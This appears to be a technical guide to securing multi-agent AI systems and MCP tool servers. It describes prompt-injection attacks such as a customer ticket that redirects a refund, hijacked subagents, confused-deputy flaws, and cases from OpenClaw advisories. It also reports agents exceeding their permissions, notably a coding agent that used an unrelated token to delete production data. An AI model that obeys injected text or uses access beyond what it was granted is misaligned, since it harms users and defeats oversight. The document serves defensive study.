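# Authentication and validation failures in AI systems whose agents spawn subagents and call tools

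## The parts of an agent system and the three checks between them

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. The model produces only text. When it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, the software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. Many systems now combine several agents. A coordinator receives the user's request, divides the work, and starts subagents, each of which does part of the task with its own tools.

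An agent system has many points where one part acts on a request from another. At each point, software has to check who is asking, whether that party may do what it asks, and whether the content of the request is acceptable. Security researchers keep finding agent systems that lack one of these checks, or that run it once at the start and never again. A stranger can also sometimes steer the model just by writing text that the agent will later read, a problem that older software did not have.

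### A support desk with two subagents

Suppose an employee of an online shop tells the company's support coordinator to resolve a ticket. In the ticket, a customer complains that the shop charged her $38 twice and that the checkout page showed an error. The coordinator's model first writes a tool call to read the ticket. Software sends the call to the ticket server, a tool server (a service that offers tools to agents), which returns the ticket's text.

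The model then writes two handoffs, which are messages that give a task to another agent. The first goes to a billing subagent, which can make refunds. Its model writes a tool call for a $38 refund. The payments server receives the call and sends its own request to the bank's interface, and the refund goes through. The second handoff goes to a diagnostics subagent, which has a shell on the machine that stores the logs. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and it will run nearly any command that its account on the machine permits. The subagent's model writes a command that searches the checkout logs for the error.

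The company has one more rule: a refund above $50 needs the employee's approval. The system has seven connections in all.

| Connection | What passes over it |
|---|---|
| Employee to coordinator | The request, and any approval of a large refund |
| Coordinator to ticket server | Tool calls that read or update tickets |
| Coordinator to billing subagent | A handoff: which charge to refund, and why |
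| Coordinator to diagnostics subagent | A handoff: which error to look into |
| Billing subagent to payments server | Tool calls that make refunds |
| Payments server to the bank's interface | The instruction that moves money |
| Diagnostics subagent to shell | Commands |

Each of these is a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts that should not fully trust each other. The refund crosses four of them between the employee and the bank, and the bank's computers can observe only the last. The delegation chain is the sequence of handoffs from the user to the agent that acts. Much of the trouble in these systems comes from information lost along this chain, such as who the user was or exactly what the user wanted.

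### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Most tool servers for agents now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and later donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. In their July 2026 release announcement, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits.

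MCP fixes the form of the messages between a client, which is the part of the agent's software that talks to one tool server, and the server. The client can request a list of tools. For each one the server returns a name, a description for the model to read and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that deals with tool calls, tools are "model-controlled": the model can find and call them on its own, though a human should always be able to refuse a call. Without its version and bookkeeping fields, the refund call from the example would look like this:

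```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"charge": "ch_2207", "amount": 38.00}}}
```

Nothing here identifies the employee, the ticket or the agent. The full message usually carries the client's name in a separate field, but the client fills in that field itself and the protocol does not verify it. Under the specification, the field is only for display, logging and debugging, and developers should not base security decisions on it. Proof of identity has to come from whatever carries the message.

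MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages between a client and a tool server. The local one is stdio (short for standard input and output), in which the client starts the server as a process on its own machine and exchanges lines of text with it directly. The client and server need no authentication between them, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) explains, because the client launched the server itself. If the server needs passwords or keys for other services, it takes them from the settings of the environment it runs in. The network one uses HTTP, the protocol of the web, and its server typically has many clients. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a local server inside the same trust boundary as the application that started it, while a network server needs all the protections of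 an ordinary web application.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of its transports, messages have the same meaning on both transports. A developer can therefore move a tool server from a laptop to the network without changing any tool calls, but the move can remove the only thing that established who was calling. Local servers carry a different risk because they run with the same privileges as the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends running them in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, network and processes a program can reach.

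In the support desk, MCP applies to two of the seven connections, the ones to the ticket server and the payments server. It has rules for authorization over HTTP, which have changed repeatedly since 2024, but it does not govern how an application uses its models. The handoffs to the subagents, the employee's login, the shell and the bank's interface make up the other five connections, and a company that follows MCP fully must still secure them by other means.

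### Authentication, authorization and validation

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. Validation checks that the content of the request is well formed and within allowed values. Saltzer and Schroeder defined the first two separately in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request and as granting access. People who build agent systems still confuse the three, and the easiest way to distinguish them is to look at cases where one fails and the other two work.

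If the payments server accepts the client's self-reported name as proof of identity, a stranger's program can connect, give the name of the billing subagent and request a $38 refund on a real charge. The server correctly applies a sensible rule about what the billing subagent may refund, and the amount is fine. Authentication has still failed, because the caller is not the billing subagent. Zhou and colleagues found a live server for customer records that had no authentication at all, although its owner had meant it for internal use. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Of the 7,973 live network servers they identified, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, although most of those they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive behind them.

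Authorization fails when the right caller makes a well-formed request for something it isn't allowed to have. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, gives the example of a tool call that changes the account that receives a merchant's money. The new account number has the right type and format, so a schema accepts it, but the account belongs to an attacker. No schema can catch this, because the call doesn't contain any information about whether the account belongs to the merchant. In the support desk, the equivalent would be a correct-looking refund on another customer's charge.

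Mellafe Zuvic describes a validation failure in an early version of the paper's own defence, a program that checks tool calls before they run. The program was supposed to refuse any payment above a ceiling by testing whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers have a special numeric value, "not a number", for the results of meaningless calculations, and every greater-than comparison with it is false, so a payment with that value passed the test. A call from a genuine caller to an approved payee could therefore go through with a meaningless amount. The repaired program allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

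### The confused deputy

A system can also fail when every check appears to pass. The standard example is a story that Norm Hardy called "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a file in the system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to anything in that directory, including the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

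The operating system had correctly identified the compiler, the compiler had the permission, and the file name was valid. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to specify which it was using. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks an authority induces it to use its own on their behalf. Hardy also found the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could not refuse all file names in the system directory, since some users had legitimate reasons to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need an update whenever someone added one. The code was correct until somebody other than its authors granted the compiler a new permission.

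Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single unforgeable object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wants output in a certain file gives the compiler the capability for that file. A user with no right to write to the billing records has no capability for them to give, and the compiler never needs to determine whose authority it is using.

An agent system is a chain of deputies, each using its own authority to act on another's request. The payments server in the example can refund any charge the shop has made, because it uses the same identity with the bank whoever is behind the request. The billing subagent can call the payments server for any reason. If the bank relies on the payments server to check requests, and the payments server relies on the billing subagent, a request that nobody was entitled to make can reach the bank. A capability-like arrangement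 would give the billing subagent the right to refund one particular charge. Security engineers now propose narrowed credentials for subagents based on this idea.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation rules out this kind of inherited trust: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that a system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If the employee approves a $60 refund and the billing subagent then sends a call for $600, the approval gives no protection unless the payments server compares it with the call it receives.

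The current version of MCP applies the same rule in a small case. When a tool server has to store something between calls, such as a half-finished order, it gives the agent an identifier to present next time. Servers that authenticate their callers should treat the identifier only as a name and check on every call whether the caller may use it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended basing access decisions on permission instead of exclusion. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that denies access lets someone in and may go unnoticed. The payment of "not a number" dollars is a modern example, because the faulty test checked only for reasons to refuse the payment, and none applied.

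### Prompt injection and the untrusted model

Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, but an agent's next action depends on everything its model has read. The model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's ticket as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts how the sequence continues. If the ticket contains a sentence directing the refund to a different customer's charge, the model may treat that sentence as part of its task. This is prompt injection: text in material an agent reads that the model takes as instructions. The Record, a security news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it.

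The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. Developers can try to detect injected text, label the data as data, or train models to give priority to real instructions, but all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The centre prefers to regard a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, it advises reducing the risk and impact of attacks, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining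 risk is intolerable.

Models vary widely in how often they follow injected instructions. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests on 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a step the user's task required. The cheaper models, which a company might pick for high-volume work, attempted the forbidden call in about 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in about 19%. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. These were attempts in a test environment, not actual thefts, and both groups contained outliers. Better models may well reduce the problem, but a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence about the next attack someone writes. A company that depends on the model's good judgment also weakens its security whenever it switches a subagent to a cheaper model.

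The design rule is therefore the untrusted-model assumption, which says that security must hold even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) states it as a test: an agent under the complete control of injected text still cannot exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells access controls for agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but Mellafe Zuvic independently draws the same trust boundary, with the tools and the software that runs the agent inside it and the model outside. The rule applies whether the bad output comes from an injected ticket or from a model that someone tampered with before it was installed, because the tool call looks the same in both cases and the same check should stop it.

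The assumption settles several design questions, such as where to enforce the rule about refunds above $50. A sentence in the coordinator's instructions is not enough, because the model can ignore it. The billing subagent also can't enforce the rule by checking the handoff for a statement that the employee has approved, because a model wrote the handoff. The payments server has to hold the refund until the employee's approval arrives by a route that no model can write to.

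The assumption does not make a hijacked agent harmless within its authority. If the company allows the billing subagent to refund any charge of up to $50, an attacker who controls its model can refund one $49 charge after another, and every call will be within the rules. The assumption gives more protection when the grant is narrower. The diagnostics subagent has a broader grant than its task requires. It needs to search some logs, but its shell will run whatever its account permits, so anyone who can write a support ticket should be treated as having that account.

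## Mapping who can ask what of whom

An agent system can lack a check because nobody noticed that a connection needed one. Security engineers look for such gaps through threat modelling, in which they draw the parts of a system and ask what could go wrong at each. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies this method to systems of several agents. OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. Agentic Threat Modeling, an open process with worked examples, has ten phases, including one for trust boundaries and one for the flow of assets. For the support desk, it is enough to list the parties, connections and credentials, and then work out who authenticates the caller, who authorizes the action and who validates the content on each connection.

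### Drawing the support desk

The list of parties should include everyone and everything that sends a request or writes text that a model will read. For the support desk, that means the employee, the coordinator, the two subagents, the ticket server, the payments server, the bank and the shell. It also means the customer, because the coordinator's model reads her ticket even though she never connects to an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, says in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that tools, outside data sources and memory stores can each introduce vulnerabilities, so the list should also include any of these that an agent relies on.

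The running system is the best source for the list of connections, because design documents only describe what someone intended. That means checking the servers in each agent's settings, the accounts on each machine, and the addresses that the firewall lets each machine reach.

For each credential, the list should record where it is, which programs can read it, and everything it permits, which is easy to miss. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a stage at which a company has listed its agents' credentials but could not say during an incident what those credentials give access to or who owns them.

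Each answer to the three questions has to name a piece of software and the fact on which it bases its decision. "The coordinator's instructions forbid it" counts as nobody under the untrusted-model assumption. "Only our own staff can reach that server" is a guess until somebody tests it. The exposed customer-records server that Zhou and colleagues found was also meant for internal use. A plausible first version of the support desk would give these 21 answers:

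| Connection | Who authenticates the caller? | Who authorizes the action? | Who validates the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to coordinator | The company's login system, by password | The coordinator's software: support staff may open any ticket | Nobody |
| Coordinator to ticket server | The ticket server, by a key | The ticket server: the key opens every ticket | The ticket server, against its schema |
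| Coordinator to billing subagent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Coordinator to diagnostics subagent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Billing subagent to payments server | The payments server, by a key | The payments server: the key permits a refund of any charge | The payments server: the charge exists and the amount is a positive, finite number |
| Payments server to the bank's interface | The bank, by the shop's credential | The bank: the shop may refund its own charges | The bank: the refund is no larger than the charge |
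| Diagnostics subagent to shell | The operating system, by account | The operating system, by the account's permissions | Nobody |

Eight of the answers are "nobody", but these gaps are not equally serious. The employee writes to the coordinator in ordinary sentences, and no fixed rule can tell whether a sentence is acceptable. The handoffs may also be less exposed than they look, because an outsider has no obvious way to insert one if the coordinator and the subagents run inside one program. Even perfect authentication of the coordinator would prove only that its model wrote the handoff, and would give no evidence that the employee wanted the refund. A missing check on a handoff is tolerable if a later check compensates for it.

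Finding a missing check requires following each request along its whole path. Nothing on a refund's path compares it with the ticket that the employee opened, so a refund on a different customer's charge would go through, even though the answers for the payments server and the bank look reasonable in their own rows. The company's rule about refunds above $50 doesn't appear in any of the 21 answers, so no software enforces it.

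Automated tools can miss the same thing. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, the developer of a code scanner says the scanner would flag a database query as a possible injection flaw without recognizing that the query's contents came from a model's tool call. That call in turn came from user input that had crossed three trust boundaries with no validation.

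### Connections missing from the map

The table covers only intended connections. The diagnostics subagent's row ends at the shell, but a shell can read files and open network connections. Suppose the checkout software on the same machine keeps a copy of the payments key in a settings file. If the subagent's account can read that file and the machine can reach the payments server, the subagent can make refunds, because the server would receive a valid key and a well-formed call.

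Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and searched the code until it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane, speaking for PocketOS in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest available backup was three months old.

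PocketOS's records would have wrongly shown no connection from the coding agent to Railway's production systems, and they would have listed the token by its purpose instead of by what it permitted. For the support desk, someone should log in with the diagnostics subagent's account, list every credential it can read, and try to reach each of the company's other services from that machine. Every combination of credential and service that works is a connection and needs its own row.

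A map should include every path an agent could take, even if no attacker seems likely to be interested in it, because agents can cross boundaries without an attacker. No attacker was involved at PocketOS, and agents under test in 2026 also crossed weak internal boundaries with no outside attacker. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a case from ordinary use in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

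Answers also travel back along each connection. The diagnostics subagent reports what it finds to the coordinator, and the coordinator can write to the ticket, which the customer reads. If the logs contain a password, it could reach the customer without any agent exceeding its permissions. Customers' text can also reach the agents, because checkout logs often include what customers typed. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, copied headers from an error log directly into the model's input until its developers fixed the flaw. It therefore helps to note what comes back along each connection and which model will read it.

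The map changes while the system runs because agents can spawn, or start, new agents. The coordinator might start one billing subagent in the morning and 40 in the afternoon, and some systems let subagents start others. Nobody can keep a list of individual agents current, so the map should show kinds of agent instead. For each kind, it should show which kinds it may start, which tools the new agents receive, and whose credentials they use. Credentials are a common source of trouble. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes the case of a manager agent that gives its full access to a worker with a narrow task.

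The agents may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. Schneider, in *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap*, points out that an agent may start in response to a request, finish its work and terminate, while most organizations issue credentials when they deploy the system and never revisit them. Gentyala (2026), in *Securing the Swarm*, recommends that companies register every running agent and block all traffic between agents except over connections declared in advance. Gentyala is promoting his own security framework, but the second recommendation has a clear advantage, because a connection that nobody declared fails visibly instead of working unnoticed.

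Shared credentials create a different problem. Suppose the coordinator and both subagents use one key for the ticket server, because a developer put it in a settings file that all three read. The server then treats all three as one caller, so it can't let the billing subagent read tickets without also letting it close them, and its logs won't show which agent closed one. According to Schneider, a traditional identity system may record the token and the call, but it usually can't determine why an agent invoked a tool, for which task, or on whose authority.

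On the map, agents that share a credential should count as one party that can do everything the credential permits. This may show that a subagent with a harmless job has the same powers as the coordinator. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a hypothetical case in which a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, and the token leaks to a lesser agent during a handoff. The lesser agent becomes a confused deputy with authority that nobody intended to give it, and someone who could only make requests of it can now have it delete a private project.

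### Where the failures cluster in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best-documented example of an agent system with authentication and validation failures. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run shell commands, control a browser and load "skills" written by other people. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had become the most-starred software project on GitHub by 3 March 2026. Its popularity attracted security researchers, who have publicly documented many of its flaws.

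*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories, or notices of a flaw, by the software layer where the vulnerable operation takes place. Researchers filed the advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. For some representative flaws, the paper compares the code before and after the repair. It also discusses the kinds of misplaced trust behind the flaws, but gives overall counts only by layer and severity.

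| Layer | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Input from chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter for shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container (the sandbox for tools) | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's input | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model's provider | 2 | 0.4% |
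| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The first two layers account for just over half the advisories, and both have to identify who is making each request. The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. The command filter comes third, mainly because it checked the text of commands, which a shell may interpret differently.

Many of the flaws in the chat layer arose because OpenClaw identified senders by names that other people could take. Users of Nextcloud Talk, one of the chat services, have a permanent identifier and a display name that they can change at will. OpenClaw's list of permitted senders accepted a match on either, so a stranger could get through by taking a permitted person's display name. The Telegram code accepted usernames, which people can give up and others can then claim. In an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories,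 Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 of this type. The repairs for Nextcloud Talk and Telegram removed the match on names. Before the Telegram repair, one of OpenClaw's own automated tests had confirmed that matching by username worked, so the developers had evidently regarded it as a feature. An answer on the map should therefore include what information a check relies on, because "OpenClaw checks the sender" sounds safe even when the check accepts a changeable display name.

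Together, smaller flaws in OpenClaw's gateway let an attacker go from a tool call to full control of the user's machine. A tool call could choose the address that the software connected to, and the software sent its access token to that address. Anyone who obtained the token could then change which shell commands the system would accept. Researchers had reported these flaws separately, with ratings of moderate or high. The developers restricted connections to approved addresses and closed the route to the command settings. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the problem to each layer deciding locally what to trust, with no point at which the software could examine the whole request.

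Only one advisory concerns communication between agents, but Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the low number to the novelty of this layer, so it is weak evidence of safety. They also describe a flaw in which OpenClaw stored messages from one agent to another as though the user had typed them. Neither the receiving model nor the software that builds its memory could distinguish these from messages the user had typed. The fix records where each message came from, adds a short label for the model to read, and keeps messages from other agents out of the memory. Under the assumption that the model is untrusted, the label is only a hint. The record is more useful because software outside the model can act on it.

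In a later study, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. Two language models screened the posts and agreed on 1,218 candidates, of which human reviewers kept 162. The reviewers also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues with a security tag. Two people then independently matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and a third settled disagreements. To test the screening, the researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant.

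The researchers assigned 521 weakness labels of 59 types. Access problems, which include failures of authentication, authorization and privilege management, made up 184 (35.3%). Another 96 labels were for exposure of sensitive data, 87 for injection, 61 for unsafe execution, 35 for badly protected secrets, 22 for network exposure, 18 for runaway resource use and 18 for poor monitoring. They also collected 543 suggestions from Reddit users for making OpenClaw safer, 27% of which concerned access control and narrower permissions, more than any other subject.

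Each of the 521 labels means that a report contained evidence of a weakness, but Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit it. One report can receive several labels, as did a Reddit post that described an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, unprotected passwords and missing logs. Reddit posts averaged about two labels and GitHub issues about one, so the totals lean towards the problems that users notice in their own installations. The access category combines authentication with authorization, so the 35.3% figure doesn't show which fails more often.

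Both studies suggest that anyone who reviews an agent system should examine ordinary access checks closely, but their percentages are not a reliable guide to other systems. OpenClaw supports 15 chat services, each with its own code for checking senders, so one misunderstanding could produce a dozen advisories. That would not happen at a support desk with one login system. Li and colleagues also report that in early 2026 the project had no security response team and did not require code review for submitted skills, while its popularity brought it unusual scrutiny. The total number of advisories also depends on the counting rule. Li and colleagues cite public trackers with 100 or more by April 2026, far fewer than the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues counted. Both studies examine the same software, so their agreement is not independent evidence about agents in general.

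### The OWASP categories

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has a broader list of kinds of attack and failure, though without counts. Hundreds of contributors helped OWASP compile it, and security companies now often use its category codes. Most of the categories correspond to particular places on the support desk's map.

| Category | What goes wrong | Where it could occur in the support desk |
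|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text that an agent reads changes its goal | A customer's ticket redirects a refund |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Billing subagent to payments server |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent uses inherited or leaked authority | Any connection with a shared key |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or software package is malicious or altered | Not on the map |
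| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent runs unsafe code or commands | Diagnostics subagent to shell |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in an agent's memory affects later tasks | Not on the map |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays a message between agents | The two handoffs |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through several agents | The whole delegation chain |
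| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because an agent recommends it | The employee's approval of a large refund |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Any agent |

The categories overlap. If a ticket causes the diagnostics subagent to find and use the payments key, the incident involves at least ASI01, ASI03 and ASI05. The missing checks on the handoffs belong mostly to ASI07, and the payments key that can refund any charge belongs to ASI03. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten categories, but not for ASI03 or ASI07. The PocketOS deletion, which happened four months after the list came out, would fit ASI03 well.

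Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes the 2026 edition of OWASP's review, which relies on documented flaws and breaches, whereas the previous year's edition listed plausible threats. Prompt injection can be this prominent even though only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concern the model's input, because an advisory usually describes a flaw that a developer can repair, and a model's tendency to follow injected text has no complete repair. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent send a harmful request, and the request succeeds because a service lacks an access check, the advisory would cover the missing check.

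The map's seven connections leave out two categories, memory and outside software. If the support desk has a memory that carries information from one ticket to the next, every agent that writes to it can influence every agent that reads it. The company also installs software from outside, often automatically. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 someone placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. People downloaded the compromised version nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. A company that fetched the update during that time would have let an outsider's code into its agent system through a connection that few maps of agents and tools would include.

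## Authenticating the clients of a tool server

A tool server on a network can't enforce rules about who may do what until it has identified the caller. Many of the live servers Zhou and colleagues found don't check who is calling, though some were probably left open on purpose. Public records of software flaws show how other servers end up open by accident, often because their developers seem to have expected only programs on the same computer to connect.

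### How servers come to accept anyone

MCPJam Inspector, a program for developing and testing tool servers, listened by default on the address 0.0.0.0, so it accepted connections on all of the computer's network interfaces, including those that lead to the office network or the internet. A server that listens on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026), an entry in its public catalogue of known software flaws, anyone who could reach MCPJam Inspector could send it a web request that made it install a tool server, and so run code of their choice on the developer's machine. Version 1.4.3 fixes the flaw. GitLab, which keeps its own database of flaws, considers this one more severe than a similar flaw in MCP Inspector, another testing tool, where the attacker had to trick a user into clicking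 a malicious link.

UI-TARS-desktop, an agent application from ByteDance, also listened on every interface unless the developer chose an address. Its server code could run authentication checks, but only if the program that started the server supplied them. Two of ByteDance's own tool servers supplied none. One let anyone who could reach it run shell commands as the user, and the other read and wrote files. The CVE Program's *UI-TARS-desktop @agent-infra MCP Servers Bind Every Interface Without Authentication* (2026) gives this the maximum severity score of 10. A reviewer who found the authentication code could easily have concluded that the servers used it.

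The recorded fix changed the default address to 127.0.0.1. The record includes no new authentication, so a program on the same machine may still need no credential, and a developer who chooses a network address could reintroduce the original problem. The package's version number stayed at 1.2.4 across the fix, so a company can't use it to tell whether its copy has the fix. A better default would be for the server not to start on a network address until someone configures authentication.

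The same mistake was still appearing in August 2026. *CVE-2026-73296* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes two tool servers in Microsoft's UFO automation framework that had no authentication. A remote caller could take screenshots of a connected Android device, type on it and launch its apps. Microsoft fixed this in version 3.0.8.

Restricting a tool server to 127.0.0.1 reduces the number of possible callers but doesn't identify them. OpenClaw's agent controls a web browser through a service, and one route into that service required no authentication. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-28485 OpenClaw*, programs on the same computer and attackers on the local network could use that route to act inside the browser. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.12. NVD's *CVE-2026-28485*, from the US government's vulnerability database, gives a different range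 of affected versions, so it is safest to assume that every version before that fix has the flaw.

Every program on a computer is a local caller, including the user's browser and any program installed by a compromised software package. Because the browser is a local caller, a malicious link could be enough to attack MCP Inspector. If someone moved the support desk's payments server to the machine where the diagnostics subagent has its shell, and let any local program call it, the subagent could make refunds, and so could anyone who took control of the subagent through a ticket. A local tool server can avoid this problem by using stdio, which opens no network port. If it has to use HTTP, it should require a credential even from callers on its own machine.

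A server can also ask for proof of identity but accept a value that other people could supply, which doesn't prove who the client is. Zhou and colleagues found 12 servers that asked each client for an ID but never checked whether it was registered. An attacker could give the ID of a familiar application, and the approval page would then mislead the user about who was asking. The same flaw appears in OpenClaw's matching on display names and in a payments server that accepts whatever name a client reports.

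Secret keys meet that standard as long as they stay secret, and 2,312 of the servers in the survey relied on a fixed key or token. A key shows that the caller holds it, but not which employee the caller is working for. With a fixed key, there is also no standard way for that employee to log in and give consent.

### An OAuth login with an upstream service

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adapts OAuth for tool servers that use HTTP. An authorization server logs the user in and issues an access token to the program, called the client. The client sends the token with every request, and the tool server checks it. In this protocol the token is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever holds it.

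Suppose the company wants to replace the coordinator's key for the ticket server, which opens every ticket, with a login by each employee. Suppose also that the tickets are stored at an outside help-desk service where every employee has an account. The ticket server then checks tokens from the coordinator and is also a client of the help-desk service, which has its own authorization server. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth, 81 had an upstream service of this kind. They sorted the flaws they found into nine types, each corresponding to a missing or weak check somewhere in the login.

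**Finding the authorization server.** The coordinator's client software first calls the ticket server without a token. The ticket server rejects the call and returns the address of a document listing the authorization servers that the ticket server trusts. The client then fetches the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this means the agent never has to guess which authorization server to use and can't be talked into using the wrong one.

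The refusal can also list scopes, named permissions such as reading tickets, and the client should request only the ones it needs. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency's guide to securing the protocol, gives an example of what happens without scopes. Users of GitHub's tool server gave it blanket access to their accounts, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private projects and publish their contents in public ones.

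**Registering the client.** The authorization server has to know the client's ID and one or more redirect addresses for it. After a login, the server sends the user's browser to one of these addresses with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. Whoever controls that address receives the code, so much of the login's security depends on who is allowed to choose the address.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways for a client to register. With pre-registration, a person enters the client's details in advance. This suits the support desk, where one company runs both the coordinator and the ticket server, but it suits a public tool server less well because thousands of unfamiliar applications may want to connect. Dynamic client registration (DCR) solves that problem by letting a program register itself with a single request. However, many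 servers accept these requests from anyone and with any redirect address. An attacker can register their own address and persuade a user to log in, and the genuine authorization server will then send the authorization code to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues call this malicious DCR binding, and they recommend that servers accept only approved patterns of redirect address or stop using DCR.

The replacement is a client metadata document. The client publishes a page listing its name and redirect addresses, and uses the page's web address as its ID. The authorization server fetches the page and refuses any redirect address that isn't on it. An attacker can't add an address to a page on another company's website but can still publish their own page, so the server may also need to limit which domains it accepts.

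**Opening the login.** The client now opens the employee's browser at the authorization server with a request like this one:

```text
client_id             = support-desk
redirect_uri          = https://desk.shop.example/callback
resource              = https://tickets.shop.example/mcp
scope                 = tickets:read
state                 = a random value
code_challenge        = SHA-256 of a secret the client keeps
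code_challenge_method = S256
```

The authorization server should reject a client ID that nobody has registered. Zhou and colleagues call the failure to do this client blind trust. The server should also require the redirect address to match the registered one exactly; otherwise, it has an open redirect. Of the 28 servers with an open redirect, 15 let an attacker substitute an entirely different domain, and the other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that didn't exist.

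The employee logs in and sees a consent page. If the page doesn't show where the result of the login will go, the employee can't notice a wrong destination. The study calls this flaw consent page bypass. It matters most for clients on a user's own computer, because their redirect address is usually "localhost", meaning "this computer", and any program on that computer could be listening there. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the page to display the host name of the redirect address, and recommends an extra warning when the only redirect address is local.

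The state value protects the client. The authorization server returns it unchanged at the end of the login, and the client discards any response with a different value. If the value is missing or predictable (weak state), an attacker can insert the result of their own login into the employee's session. The coordinator might then work in an account that the attacker controls.

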